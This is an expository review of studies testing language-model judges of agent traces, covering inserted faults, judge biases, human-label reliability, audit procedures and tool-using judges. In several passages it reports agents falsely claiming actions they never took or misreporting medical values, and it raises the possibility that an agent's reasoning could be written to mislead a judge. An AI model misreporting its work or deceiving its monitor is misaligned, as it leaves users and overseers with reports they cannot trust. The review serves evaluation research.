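The step-checking judge did worst on runs in which the agent follows the procedure correctly but ends its reply with a false statement. For example, the agent says it has also cancelled a subscription, when nothing in the trace mentions one. The judge flagged only 9 of these 50 runs, even though it had all the observations and its prompt included the rule that replies must assert only what the observations support.

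That figure overstates the judge's performance, because most of its catches involved the same sentence. The program chose from four invented sentences, and the judge caught the one about a voucher 8 times out of 8 but the other three a combined 1 time out of 42. The judge usually discussed the reply in its explanations, and in at least 11 of them it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. A developer could miss this groundedness failure by assuming that a judge of the whole trace also checks the final reply. Four sentences and one small model are too little evidence to estimate how common the problem is.

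### A judge that flags everything, and voting

Mohammadi also gave the step-checking prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, which flagged 397 of the 400 traces. Its recall was 99%, its false-alarm rate was 100% and its Δ was about zero. Its F1 was as high as 0.85 only because three quarters of the traces were faulty. The model still identified the correct step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, even though its yes-or-no verdict was useless for telling faulty traces from clean ones. A different prompt might have helped, and the experiment can't show how much of the failure was due to the model and how much to the prompt.

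Taking a majority vote over three answers from the 14B judge increased the running time from about 10 to 30 seconds per trace and brought no measurable improvement. Voting helps when errors vary from one attempt to the next, but on the invented promises the judge often repeated the same error. The vote missed the fault in 42 of those runs, and in 32 of the 42 all three answers had missed it.

Combining judges from different model families may not help much. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) combined six judges from three families, which raised Δ only from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85. The judges' errors largely overlapped.

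### The same test on health records

Ghafouri's study also shows whether Mohammadi's results extend beyond one refund desk and two small models. It uses MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital system in which agents look up test results and place orders. Ghafouri inserted 416 faults of eight types into 193 correct runs, 137 of which came from real agents and the rest from scripts. The six judges were open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. The table shows their average results when instructed to check each step.

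| Judge's view | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Adds the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Adds the hospital system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Adds the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The first row again shows that recall can be misleading. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 79% of the 12 most dangerous faults, which included doses ten times too high. They had no evidence of these faults, because all 12 belong to types that never change the final answer.

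The same row also shows that a fault can appear in what the judge is given and still be undetectable in practice. If an agent misreports a potassium level, the final answer changes, but a judge given only that answer has nothing to compare the number with. Adding the hospital system's responses provided that comparison and raised Δ for misreported values by 0.64.

Adding the agent's reasoning lowered Δ for the same fault by 0.18. One likely cause is that judges accept the agent's account, as the early web judges often did. Reasoning written to mislead a judge could lower Δ further, but the study doesn't test this.

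Misreported values were the hardest fault to detect even with the full trace, with a Δ of 0.45. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed faulty runs, and nine mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record. Those judges detected the error but didn't treat it as a reason to flag the run, so a prompt that specifies which discrepancies matter might recover some of these cases.

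Medical training didn't help. The medically tuned MedGemma 27B had a lower Δ (0.73) than its general-purpose counterpart, Gemma 3 27B (0.81). MedGemma also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught them all.

A rule-based checker caught some of the faults that the judges missed. It caught every false claim that the agent had placed an order, but none of the wrong medical codes, most of which the judges caught. Flagging a run if either the checker or a majority of judges reported a fault raised detection from 87% to 97%. The test can't measure how many false alarms the checker would add, because Ghafouri used only clean runs that had already passed the checker.

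Rules that work on scripted runs can flag too many real ones. Mohammadi's original checker missed all 50 repeated order lookups, so he added a rule requiring the procedure's steps in exact order. The new rule caught all 50 and flagged none of the scripted clean runs. On runs by a real agent, however, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the original checker had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated more than once.

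### When the log can't show where the fault began

A judge's ability to locate a fault also depends on what it is shown. Zhu and Pu (2026) tested this in *TelemetrySuffBench*, using simulated workflows in which an agent has to update a particular record. They planted a reference to the wrong record at one of nine components. Several steps later, the agent used the reference and updated the wrong record, and a final check reported the mismatch.

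Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then read the same runs in several log formats. With full logs, they identified the step that introduced the fault in 34% to 97% of cases. When the logs contained only generic fields that OpenTelemetry can represent, the models almost always detected that the run had failed (an F1 of at least 99.5%) but identified the right step at most 0.5% of the time. In 99% of cases they picked the later step that updated the wrong record.

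Recognising the failure was easy because the reduced logs still recorded that the final check had failed, but they no longer included the content of the agent's decisions. Removing just one field from the full logs, the one that held the chosen reference, reduced step accuracy to zero for every model. A team that records tool names and error codes but no message content could detect failures reliably and still have no way to find the cause.

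Zhu and Pu also built pairs of runs that had different faulty steps but gave the judge identical text. The only defensible answer was that the evidence was insufficient, which the prompt explicitly allowed. On the more detailed of these inputs, Claude Opus 5 named a single faulty step in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44%, GPT-5.5 in 88%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. Telling the models to rule out alternative causes first reduced the rate to 0% for Claude Opus 5, 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39% for GPT-5.5, but had no effect on DeepSeek or Qwen. When the evidence was sufficient, the same instruction made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to answer more often, in 34% of cases instead of 24%.

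### Overall scores and small faults

Some judges give a trace an overall score instead of flagging faults, and a single fault may not change the score. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit one failure into traces and reports from research agents, and two annotators checked every edit. Fourteen judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, then scored the original and the edited version separately. A judge was right if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

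The best judge was right on 45.7% of the reasoning failures, and the best accuracies were 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for final reports. A tie counts as a miss, which can push accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen3 32B scored 0% on 140 reasoning pairs, which would be nearly impossible unless it gave most pairs equal scores. The study is therefore good evidence that overall scores are too coarse to register a single fault, but weaker evidence that the judges failed to notice the faults, since a judge could notice a small error and reasonably leave the overall score unchanged.

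Judges did better when they scored smaller pieces of a trace. On reasoning failures, judging individual steps raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 37% to 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24% to 55%. Fewer ties may explain some of the improvement, because a judge that gave random scores and never tied would be right half the time. Reporting how often each judge preferred the faulty version would show whether they do.

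Pass-or-fail verdicts gave higher figures in a small test in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers edited 16 agent transcripts to violate a rubric. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. With so few transcripts, the gap of three could easily be due to chance. Gemini also wrongly failed 4 of 16 transcripts that the researchers had edited to satisfy the rubric.

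### Position, length and self-preference

Researchers can use the same method to test for bias by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict. Most of this work began with judges that compare two chatbot answers, and Zheng and colleagues named three biases that researchers still look for.

A judge with position bias tends to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, such as first of two. A judge with length bias, or verbosity bias, tends to favour a longer answer even when the extra text adds nothing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference bias as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Some researchers extend the term to outputs from the same model family. Zheng and colleagues called self-preference bias "self-enhancement bias" and had too little data to tell whether their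 judges had it.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) measures position and length bias by degrading a good answer and asking a judge to choose between the two versions, once in each order. Position bias is the difference between how often the judge picks the original when it comes first and when it comes second. Length bias is how often the judge prefers a version degraded by repeating some of the original's sentences.

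KC tested a compressed 7B model as a judge of answers in four languages. In English, its position bias was only 7 percentage points, but it changed its choice on 37% of pairs when the two answers were swapped. Assuming no ties, the published rates imply that on 100 pairs the judge picked whichever answer came first on 22 and whichever came second on 15, so the two tendencies mostly cancelled out in the average. On the other 63 pairs it chose the better answer both times, so asking in both orders and discarding inconsistent verdicts would have removed every error in this small English sample. In Swahili, the judge changed its choice on 52% of pairs and was consistently wrong on some of the rest.

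The direction of length bias varies between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of five judges preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All five usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete, but preferring longer answers is a bias only if the extra material is worthless.

BabelJudge extends the design to agent traces with nine alterations, including changing an argument, removing a required one, calling a tool that doesn't exist, cutting the run off halfway and repeating steps. Trace-length bias is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the trace with pointless repeated steps. Argument accuracy is the share of pairs with an altered or missing argument in which the judge prefers the correct trace. KC reports no results for either measure.

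Evidence on how trace length affects judges is mixed. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes an "effort bias", in which judges reward irrelevant extra tool calls. It also found that judges became less accurate as traces grew longer, most sharply when they compared two full traces in one prompt. *TrajBias* (He, 2026), which tested seven judges on altered coding traces, reports no effect of length on scores. Its published summary gives too little detail to explain the difference.

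The two studies also differ in how judges treated error recovery. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, judges gave credit for any retry, even an exact repeat of a call that had just failed. In *TrajBias*, judges marked traces down for errors that the agent later fixed.

Judges did better at noticing wrong arguments. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged all 50 invented product codes, but misclassified 35 of them as a wrong choice of tool. Ghafouri's judges had a Δ between 0.83 and 0.93 on wrong patients, doses, units and codes. In AgentHallu, by contrast, judges were very poor at locating tool-use errors. The results may differ because AgentHallu uses natural errors and requires the exact step, while both fault-insertion studies use short traces in which the correct value is often stated in the request or an earlier observation.

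Ghafouri's data also show that differences in fault type can easily look like self-preference. Judges caught faults in runs by agents from their own model family 10 percentage points less often than in other runs, but the gap disappeared once Ghafouri accounted for the types of fault in each group.

### How realistic the faults are

An inserted fault is a reliable label only if the edit makes the run worse. Removing one reasoning step, as BabelJudge sometimes does, may leave the trace just as good. Automatic editing can also fail. Dev and colleagues had to correct 14 of their 16 rubric-breaking transcripts by hand, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered with writing violations.

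Edits can also leave clues. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunds the full price but its reply still gives the smaller, authorised amount, because the program kept the original reply. A judge that reads the steps can notice the mismatch without checking the policy. The mismatch doesn't explain the whole result, since the judge also caught every skipped check in runs where the amounts agreed.

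Like Duan and colleagues' ranking model, Zhu and Pu's judges did much worse on natural failures than on planted faults. With full logs, the best models located 97% of the planted faults. On 218 natural failures from TraceElephant, a public collection of failed agent runs, the five models located 10% to 24%. The researchers shortened long requests in those traces, which may account for part of the drop.

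Researchers also choose the proportions in which inserted faults occur. Mohammadi had the 14B model do the refund job itself in 60 runs. The rule-based checks found faults in 13 runs, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these 13, and 44 of the 50 inserted early stops in the same session. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read as though it had resolved the case. The inserted early stops all ended with a message saying that the agent was still looking into it.

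## Studies of human reviewers

When researchers insert faults into traces, they know the correct answers, but most other tests of model judges rely on human labels. If a reviewer misses a failure, the judge is marked wrong for catching it and right for missing it. To show that the labels are reliable, researchers usually have two people label the same traces and report how often they agree.

### Agreement by question

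| Question | Study | Reviewers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the web agent succeed? | Lù and colleagues | 89.3% |
| Did the phone agent succeed? | *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | 88.4% |
| Is the result of the run wrong? | Liu and colleagues | 98.9% |
| What kind of error caused it? | Liu and colleagues | 81.9% |
| Which step is responsible? | Liu and colleagues | 77.9% |

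The two figures for success are close, but they cover different shares of the data. In AgentRewardBench, only GPT-4o's runs on WebArena had a second reader. In MobileJudgeBench, the test set of phone agent traces, two to four graduate students labelled every trace independently, then settled disagreements by discussion.

Some of this agreement is due to chance. About half of the MobileJudgeBench runs succeeded, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. After correcting for chance, 88.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.77. The WebArena figure gives about the same kappa if GPT-4o succeeded on WebArena about as often as the other agents.

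Correcting for chance also narrows the gap in agreement between judging success and finding the faulty step. Two people each picking a step at random from a 7.6-step trace, the average length in AgentHallu, would agree 13% of the time. Agreement of 77.9% therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.75, close to the figures for judging success.

However, AgentHallu's annotators had the correct answer to every task, so deciding whether a run was wrong mostly meant comparing two answers. The 98.9% is therefore not evidence that people can recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. The annotators also had help with the harder questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out solutions based on the correct answer, models then used these solutions to suggest which step was responsible, and the annotators checked the suggestions.

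Two people who start from the same suggestion will probably agree more often than two who start without one. The labels may also be biased towards how these models interpret a trace, which could favour GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when they are tested as judges.

Annotators' agreement on the faulty step ranged from 69.2% on general-assistant tasks to 85.4% on tool-use tasks. Model judges, by contrast, were worst at locating tool-use errors. This may be partly because the annotators could compare the agent's calls with a reference solution, while the judges had only the request and the trace.

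*OSReward* used a stricter procedure for its desktop traces. Three annotators independently read every screenshot, thought and action, then reached a consensus, which another reviewer checked. The researchers discarded runs that still had quality problems instead of labeling them. This should make the remaining labels more reliable, but it may also exclude some of the ambiguous runs that a judge would have to score in practice.

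### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose each reviewer gives the right verdict with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Agreement of 88.4% between two students then implies that *a* is about 0.94, so a single student would match the final labels, which had been through discussion, about 94% of the time. The best judge on MobileJudgeBench matched 90.9% of these labels. The judge was therefore probably a little less accurate than one student, even though 90.9% is higher than the agreement between two students.

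Reviewers' mistakes are often correlated, because a detail that one reviewer misses is likely to be missed by another. In one AgentRewardBench task, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot. It opened one with a phone screenshot, but the run was still labeled a "success". Rosset and colleagues found the error when they rechecked a sample. A second reviewer could easily have made the same mistake.

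Reviewers can also influence one another. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, second annotators who knew slightly less about a topic often deferred to the first annotator. This raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. To measure accuracy directly, researchers need some items whose answers they already know.

### Known answers hidden among real claims

*DeepFact* (March 2026) used such items to test specialists who checked research reports written by agents. The specialists were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each with a first-author publication in the relevant area. They wrote research questions in their own fields, and three research agents wrote reports on them. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The main test set has 15 reports, which implies only five students.

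The students checked about 40 claims per report against the published literature and marked each as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. The researchers counted contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. The selection favoured claims important to the report or flagged by a model as likely wrong.

Of the 621 claims in the test set, 143 had known answers. The researchers made 120 of these by altering real sentences to make them false, for example by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualifier or misattributing a citation. The other 23 were true, narrow claims whose sources the researchers had confirmed. The students knew that some claims were tests and that full payment depended on passing them, but they did not know which ones.

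The students got 60.8% of the known-answer claims right without help from a model, despite reporting high confidence. Fatigue and time pressure are more likely causes of the low score than bad test items, because the students accepted 99.3% of the intended answers when they later saw the claims and how the researchers had made them. In the pilot, a hard claim could take hours to check, and annotators became less attentive as they worked through a report.

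The students judged 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly, but a student who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, because 84% of the claims were false. The students' 87 correct answers include between 64 and 87 of the 120 false claims (53% to 73%), depending on how many of the 23 true ones they got right.

False claims were much rarer in the rest of the test set, at 27%. If the students accepted 21 of the 23 true claims, they must have caught 66 of the 120 false ones. At those rates, they would label a little over 80% of the ordinary claims correctly. The study is therefore strong evidence that these specialists missed many false claims, but it doesn't show that 40% of expert labels are wrong. Natural errors may also be easier or harder to notice than the altered sentences.

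### Auditing a model's objections

The researchers then changed the students' task from labelling claims to settling disputes about them. They call the procedure Audit-then-Score:

1. A model, called the challenger, checks every claim in the current version of the benchmark.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and an explanation.
3. An auditor compares this explanation with the existing one and accepts the change only if the new case is stronger.
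4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the challenger receives its score against that version.

The students audited three challengers in turn, without knowing how good each one was. They were warned in their instructions that both the model's verdicts and their own labels contained errors.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on known answers |
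|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The paper attributes the rise to "four AtS rounds", but the first round was unaided. The three audits together took about half as much time as the original labelling.

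Even if the students became more suspicious and rejected more claims, that can't explain the whole improvement. Their final score of 90.9% means 130 correct answers, so they accepted at least 10 of the true claims and caught at least 107 of the 120 false ones (89%), up from at most 73% before the audits. The false-alarm rate is much less certain because the set had only 23 true claims, and the students could have wrongly rejected anywhere from none to 13 of them.

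DeepFact-Eval, the challenger in the last two audits, is an agent that checks claims in long reports. It reads the whole report to work out what a claim means in context, then plans several searches and summarises the documents they return. Next, it writes follow-up questions for each document to recover details the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again. Otherwise, it gives a verdict with an explanation.

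With GPT-4.1, this agent matched 83.4% of the final benchmark labels at a cost of $1.16 per claim. SAFE, an older search-based method, matched 55.9% with the same model. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the agent's cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered its match rate to 76.3%. When the agent checked claims one at a time with GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1, its match rate rose to 87.2%.

### Whether auditing imports the model's errors

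An auditor who accepts a persuasive but wrong objection turns the model's mistake into a reference label. *DeepFact* looked for this by tracking whether the student and the agent were right about each known-answer claim, and whether the student was right after the audit. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Student before the audit | Agent | Claims | Student after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
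| Right | Right | 64 | 64 right |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 right, 8 wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 right, 4 wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 16 wrong |

The students gave up a correct label on only 4 of the 23 claims where the agent could have misled them. They accepted its correction on 32 of the 40 claims where they had been wrong. The agent alone judged 73% of the claims correctly and the students judged 80% correctly after the audit, so they weren't just copying its verdicts.

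The 16 shared mistakes were a bigger problem than the 4 imported ones. The model flags a label only when its own answer differs, so it misses any mistake that it shares with the current label. A different model may expose the mistake later. The students had only 13 wrong answers left after the third audit, so they must have corrected at least 3 of the 16 by then.

These counts add up to the accuracy after the first audit, so they appear to describe only the weakest challenger. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining ones may come with more convincing explanations. The students might also trust a model more after seeing it correct them. The same breakdown of known-answer results for the second and third audits would show whether either effect occurred.

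The study also had no control group that checked the claims again without a model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time, or from looking at a difficult claim for a second, third and fourth time. About a month after the audits, the students relabelled the ordinary claims and matched 92.7% of their earlier decisions. That is a good sign that their decisions were stable, but they could see all the agents' verdicts and explanations, so they could easily have repeated an error they had taken from an agent.

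The final labels probably favour DeepFact-Eval too. In two of the three audits, it supplied the objections that the students used to revise the benchmark. Wherever they accepted a wrong objection, the benchmark now counts DeepFact-Eval's mistake as a correct answer. *DeepFact* acknowledges that repeated updates could tune a benchmark to a challenger's tendencies, and proposes a new expert check once more than 5% of the labels have changed.

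The researchers applied a similar check to older datasets of factual claims. In a sample of 200 claims from one of them, ExpertQA, the agent disagreed with 90 of the labels. Experts who saw neither the label nor the agent's verdict then relabelled 30 of the disputed claims, and agreed with the agent on 28. This is good evidence of errors in the original labels, although the experts could use language models and so might have shared some of the agent's mistakes. Rechecking only the disputed claims can also raise the agent's score but never lower it, because claims that the agent and the dataset both got wrong still count as correct.

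### Experts and a judge on the same reports

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with experts on two kinds of question, using research reports about computer science. The first was whether the literature supports a claim, which usually has a right answer. The second was which of two reports is better, which often has no right answer. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each report's coverage, its relevance and two aspects of its citations.

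To measure preferences, five experts ranked sets of three reports, with ties allowed. Two experts ranked each set, and they agreed on 55.0% of the resulting 600 pairs. The judge's overall score agreed with the experts on 51.6%, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other, mainly because their own agreement was so low.

Many of their disagreements may have been mild. The 55.0% figure counts cases where one expert declared a tie and the other preferred a report as disagreements. The paper reports that giving half credit in such cases raises agreement to 82.9%, but this can't be right, since half credit for all the remaining 45% would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit would fit the figure, and would mean that the experts preferred opposite reports in about 17% of pairs and otherwise disagreed only about whether a difference was large enough to matter.

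Agreement also depended heavily on which research systems were in the comparison:

| Systems compared | Two experts | Judge and expert |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| One of the best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The experts, the judge and the instructions were the same in every row. A researcher could therefore report that this judge agrees with experts 43% or 84% of the time just by choosing different systems. The lower figure is more relevant to a developer choosing between two good agents.

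Agreement between the judge and the experts may also depend on how well the experts know the topic. The judge's overall score matched their preferences in 65.0% of 60 pairs on questions close to their field, and in 57.3% of 75 pairs on questions they had written about their own research. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a researcher with general knowledge of the field more than a specialist. That is plausible, but with so few pairs the gap could be due to chance, or to differences between the two groups of questions.

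A follow-up gives some support to their explanation. The experts reviewed 151 passages on which they and the judge had disagreed about relevance, and could keep their answer, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. They kept their answer 15% to 17% of the time, both on their own questions and on questions merely close to their field. But they switched to the judge's answer more often on questions close to their field, and called the difference subjective more often on their own. The passages came from only 20 reports and a few experts, so the evidence is weaker than the number 151 suggests. If the pattern holds, generalist auditors would accept more model errors than the specialists in *DeepFact* did.

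Hwang and colleagues recruited 15 researchers to check the citations for 80 claims chosen by the judge, using excerpts from the sources. The researchers and the judge agreed on whether the sources fully supported the claim in 69% of cases. The judge was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements, so it accepted about 21 claims that the researchers rejected and rejected about 4 that they accepted.

The researchers often found claims from one research system, Elicit, confusing, and leaving it out raised agreement to 75%. The instructions were also strict, since a claim passed only if the sources supported every part of it. The paper does not report how often two researchers agreed on the same claim, so the 69% agreement could reflect an inaccurate judge, a difficult task or both.

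### What reviewers see and what they have to decide

Three other papers checked a judge of research reports against people, with very different results. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had reviewers assess scores that the judge had already given. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) collected people's own verdicts.

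| Study | What reviewers had to decide | Saw the judge's verdict? | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Whether the cited sources fully support a claim | No | 69% |
| Shi and colleagues | Whether the judge's score and reasoning are "reasonable" | Yes | 97.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Whether a report endorses one specified false conclusion | No | 99.7% |
| Artiles and colleagues | Which of two reports is better | No | 68% |

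The 97.5% is the weakest evidence of the four. Five reviewers checked the judge's scores on 254 criteria across ten evaluations and marked 1,238 of 1,270 individual judgments as reasonable. Reviewers can call a score reasonable even if they would have given a different one. For example, a reviewer who would have given a report 6 out of 10 might accept both 5 and 7. The reviewers also read the judge's explanation before deciding, which could have persuaded them. Persuasion may also be why Rosset and colleagues' reviewers changed their labels after reading an explanation.

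Another reason for doubt is that the reviewers hardly agreed at all on which scores were unreasonable. All five endorsed 225 of the criteria, and the 32 objections were spread over the other 29. On at least 26 of those, only one reviewer objected. These counts give a multi-rater kappa between 0.02 and 0.07.

Shi and colleagues report a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, of 0.95. AC1 suits data where nearly every answer is the same, because kappa can be low on such data even if the reviewers are careful. Neither statistic shows whether the judge is good or the reviewers approve almost everything. Hiding some deliberately wrong scores among the real ones, as DeepFact did with claims, would have shown whether the reviewers noticed them.

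Zhu and colleagues used a stronger procedure. Two annotators who had not seen the judge's verdicts independently labelled 300 reports and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The judge's verdict differed from the final label on just one report, for a kappa of 0.993. However, the question was unusually narrow, because the judge received the exact false conclusion to look for in each report and only had to decide whether the report adopted it or merely mentioned, quoted or refuted it. Near-perfect agreement is therefore possible without showing people the judge's answer, but this result is little evidence of how the same judge would do on a broader question, such as whether a report is accurate.

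Artiles and colleagues had 50 experts each compare one pair of research reports written by agents, with five experts per pair. The judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge also chose the report that most experts preferred in 8 of the 10 pairs. Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge follows the experts' consensus more closely than a typical expert does.

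The sample is too small to establish that the judge agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with each other. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. That 58% is not far above the 50% expected if two people chose between two reports at random, so the experts had only a weak consensus for a judge to follow. Even a judge that chose the majority's favourite in every pair would have agreed with individual experts only 72% to 78% of the time.

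## Experiments that give the judge tools, reference answers or rubrics

A judge can reach the wrong verdict because it lacks evidence of what happened, lacks the right answer, or misreads the evidence it has. Researchers have tried to fix these problems by giving judges tools, reference answers and better rubrics.

### Judges that gather evidence

An ordinary judge works from a fixed set of material. You and colleagues describe a judge that gathers its own evidence as a loop:

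*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *s*ₜ),  *o*ₜ = Ω(*a*ₜ),  *s*ₜ₊₁ = *u*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ),  *ŷ* = *g*(*s*ₙ)

Here *s*ₜ is everything the judge has so far, starting with the trace and the rubric. The policy π picks the next check *a*ₜ, such as opening a file. Ω carries out the check and returns an observation *o*ₜ, which *u* adds to *s*ₜ. After the last check, *g* turns *s*ₙ into a verdict.

In one run from *AJ-Bench*, an agent had to name three films that each opened on the same day in mainland China and the United States in 2024. To check one of the agent's answers, *The Beekeeper*, the judge opened three of the pages the agent had cited for it. One page listed January 12 for both countries, and the judge marked the film as correct. On a task about files, the judge listed the directory, opened the file the agent had written, and compared its entries with the source files.

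*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave its name to the approach of having the judge gather evidence. Three coding agents attempted 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total, such as saving images to a given folder. Three experts checked whether the agents met each requirement, then debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Before the debate, pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. The evidence-gathering judge matched the consensus about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for an ordinary judge.

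The experts found that the agents met 22% to 45% of the requirements if prerequisites are ignored. A judge that always answered "not met" would have agreed with the experts about 63% of the time. The ordinary judge did hardly better than that, while the judge with tools did much better.

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the judge cost $30.58 and took about two hours, while the experts cost $1,297.50 and took 86.5 hours. The experts' figures imply a wage of $15 an hour, which is low for expert work, so the real saving could be larger.

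### Tools on a wider range of tasks

Zhuge and colleagues tested only coding agents. *AJ-Bench*, released in April 2026, has 516 traces from 155 tasks in web search, files and databases, and office software. For everything except web search, the researchers replayed the agent's recorded actions to restore the final state so the judge could inspect it. Most labels came from human annotators or checking scripts that people had reviewed. For the broad searches, six models voted on the labels.

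The main comparison ran two models with and without tools. Average F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These averages give seven categories equal weight, although the three office categories contain a fifth of the traces. Weighting by the number of traces reduces GPT-5 mini's gain from 13.4 to about 9.5 points and raises DeepSeek's from 12.8 to about 14.

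The table shows DeepSeek's results first without tools, then with them. For the two search categories, the last two columns count individual items in an answer instead of whole runs.

| Category | Traces | F1 | Failures it passed | Successes it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 27 | 64 → 72 | 44% → 41% | 70% → 83% |
| Deep web search | 156 | 63 → 82 | 21% → 36% | 51% → 83% |
| Files | 129 | 60 → 73 | 50% → 49% | 70% → 91% |
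| Databases | 100 | 66 → 73 | 70% → 57% | 89% → 94% |
| PowerPoint | 42 | 58 → 83 | 11% → 11% | 46% → 79% |
| Word | 24 | 70 → 79 | 39% → 28% | 75% → 83% |
| Excel | 38 | 70 → 80 | 33% → 19% | 72% → 79% |

The gap between the last two columns widened in every category for both DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini, so tools made both judges better at telling successes from failures. But DeepSeek still marked about half of the failed file tasks and more than half of the failed database tasks as successful, even though it could open the files and query the database.

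Most of these errors happened after the judge had found the evidence. On file tasks, only about 7% of DeepSeek's errors came from a missing or wrong tool call. In 56% the judge misread what a tool returned, and in 37% it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. In one case, an agent was told to move all files with duplicate content to a new folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge noticed this, considered whether the instruction covered every copy, and passed the run because the agent's reading was "defensible". The checking script required every copy to move, though the instruction is ambiguous enough that the script's label is also open to dispute.

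In another error, the judge confirmed that a required file didn't exist and wrote that the agent had failed to create it, but the recorded verdict was a pass. The researchers suspect that the judge ran out of tokens or that the program parsed an earlier part of the judge's output.

Tools didn't always help. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 when it had tools. GPT-5 mini scored 60.8 on broad searches without tools, 65.9 with tools in the main setup, and 51.1 with tools in a ReAct-style setup. Extra reasoning had mixed results. GPT-5 mini's average rose from 72.4 to 76.0 at medium effort, then fell to 73.8 at high effort. Allowing more checks helped more consistently. DeepSeek's scores rose in the categories tested as the limit went from 1 to 32 turns, with most of the gain coming early.

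A better model can help a judge as much as tools can. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools and about two points below DeepSeek with tools. Newer models have superseded all three, and a current model might use the evidence better.

AJ-Bench also suits judges that use tools unusually well, because it excludes searches whose answers change quickly and office tasks whose final state the researchers couldn't reproduce. By contrast, a judge that inspects a live shop database an hour after a run may find that another customer has changed the record it needs.

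### Designs, costs and risks

Evidence-gathering judges differ in how much control they have over which checks to run. In the simplest designs in You and colleagues' survey, a fixed rule sends each kind of claim to a particular tool. Other judges call a tool only when the existing evidence looks weak, or use each result to choose the next check. The most active ones run new tests, for example by operating an application that the agent built. Code execution and search were the most common interfaces among the 34 tool-using judges for which the survey counted them. Some systems also divide the work among several models that check different points or challenge each other's reasoning.

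More elaborate judge designs don't reliably score higher. You et al. compared five of them with three ordinary reasoning judges on three benchmarks of response pairs and found "no uniform agentic advantage". TIR-Judge, the best of the five, led on one benchmark (83.7% against 73.9%) but trailed on another (66.7% against 67.7%). The comparison is weak evidence about judging agents that change an environment, because the judges use different underlying models and response pairs have no database or file system to inspect.

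Gathering evidence also takes time and money. The judge in *VeriCUA* (2026), which checks computer-using agents, makes tens of model and tool calls per trace, about ten times as many as a judge that answers in one call. The paper describes this judge as better suited to filtering runs and assigning training rewards than to interactive use.

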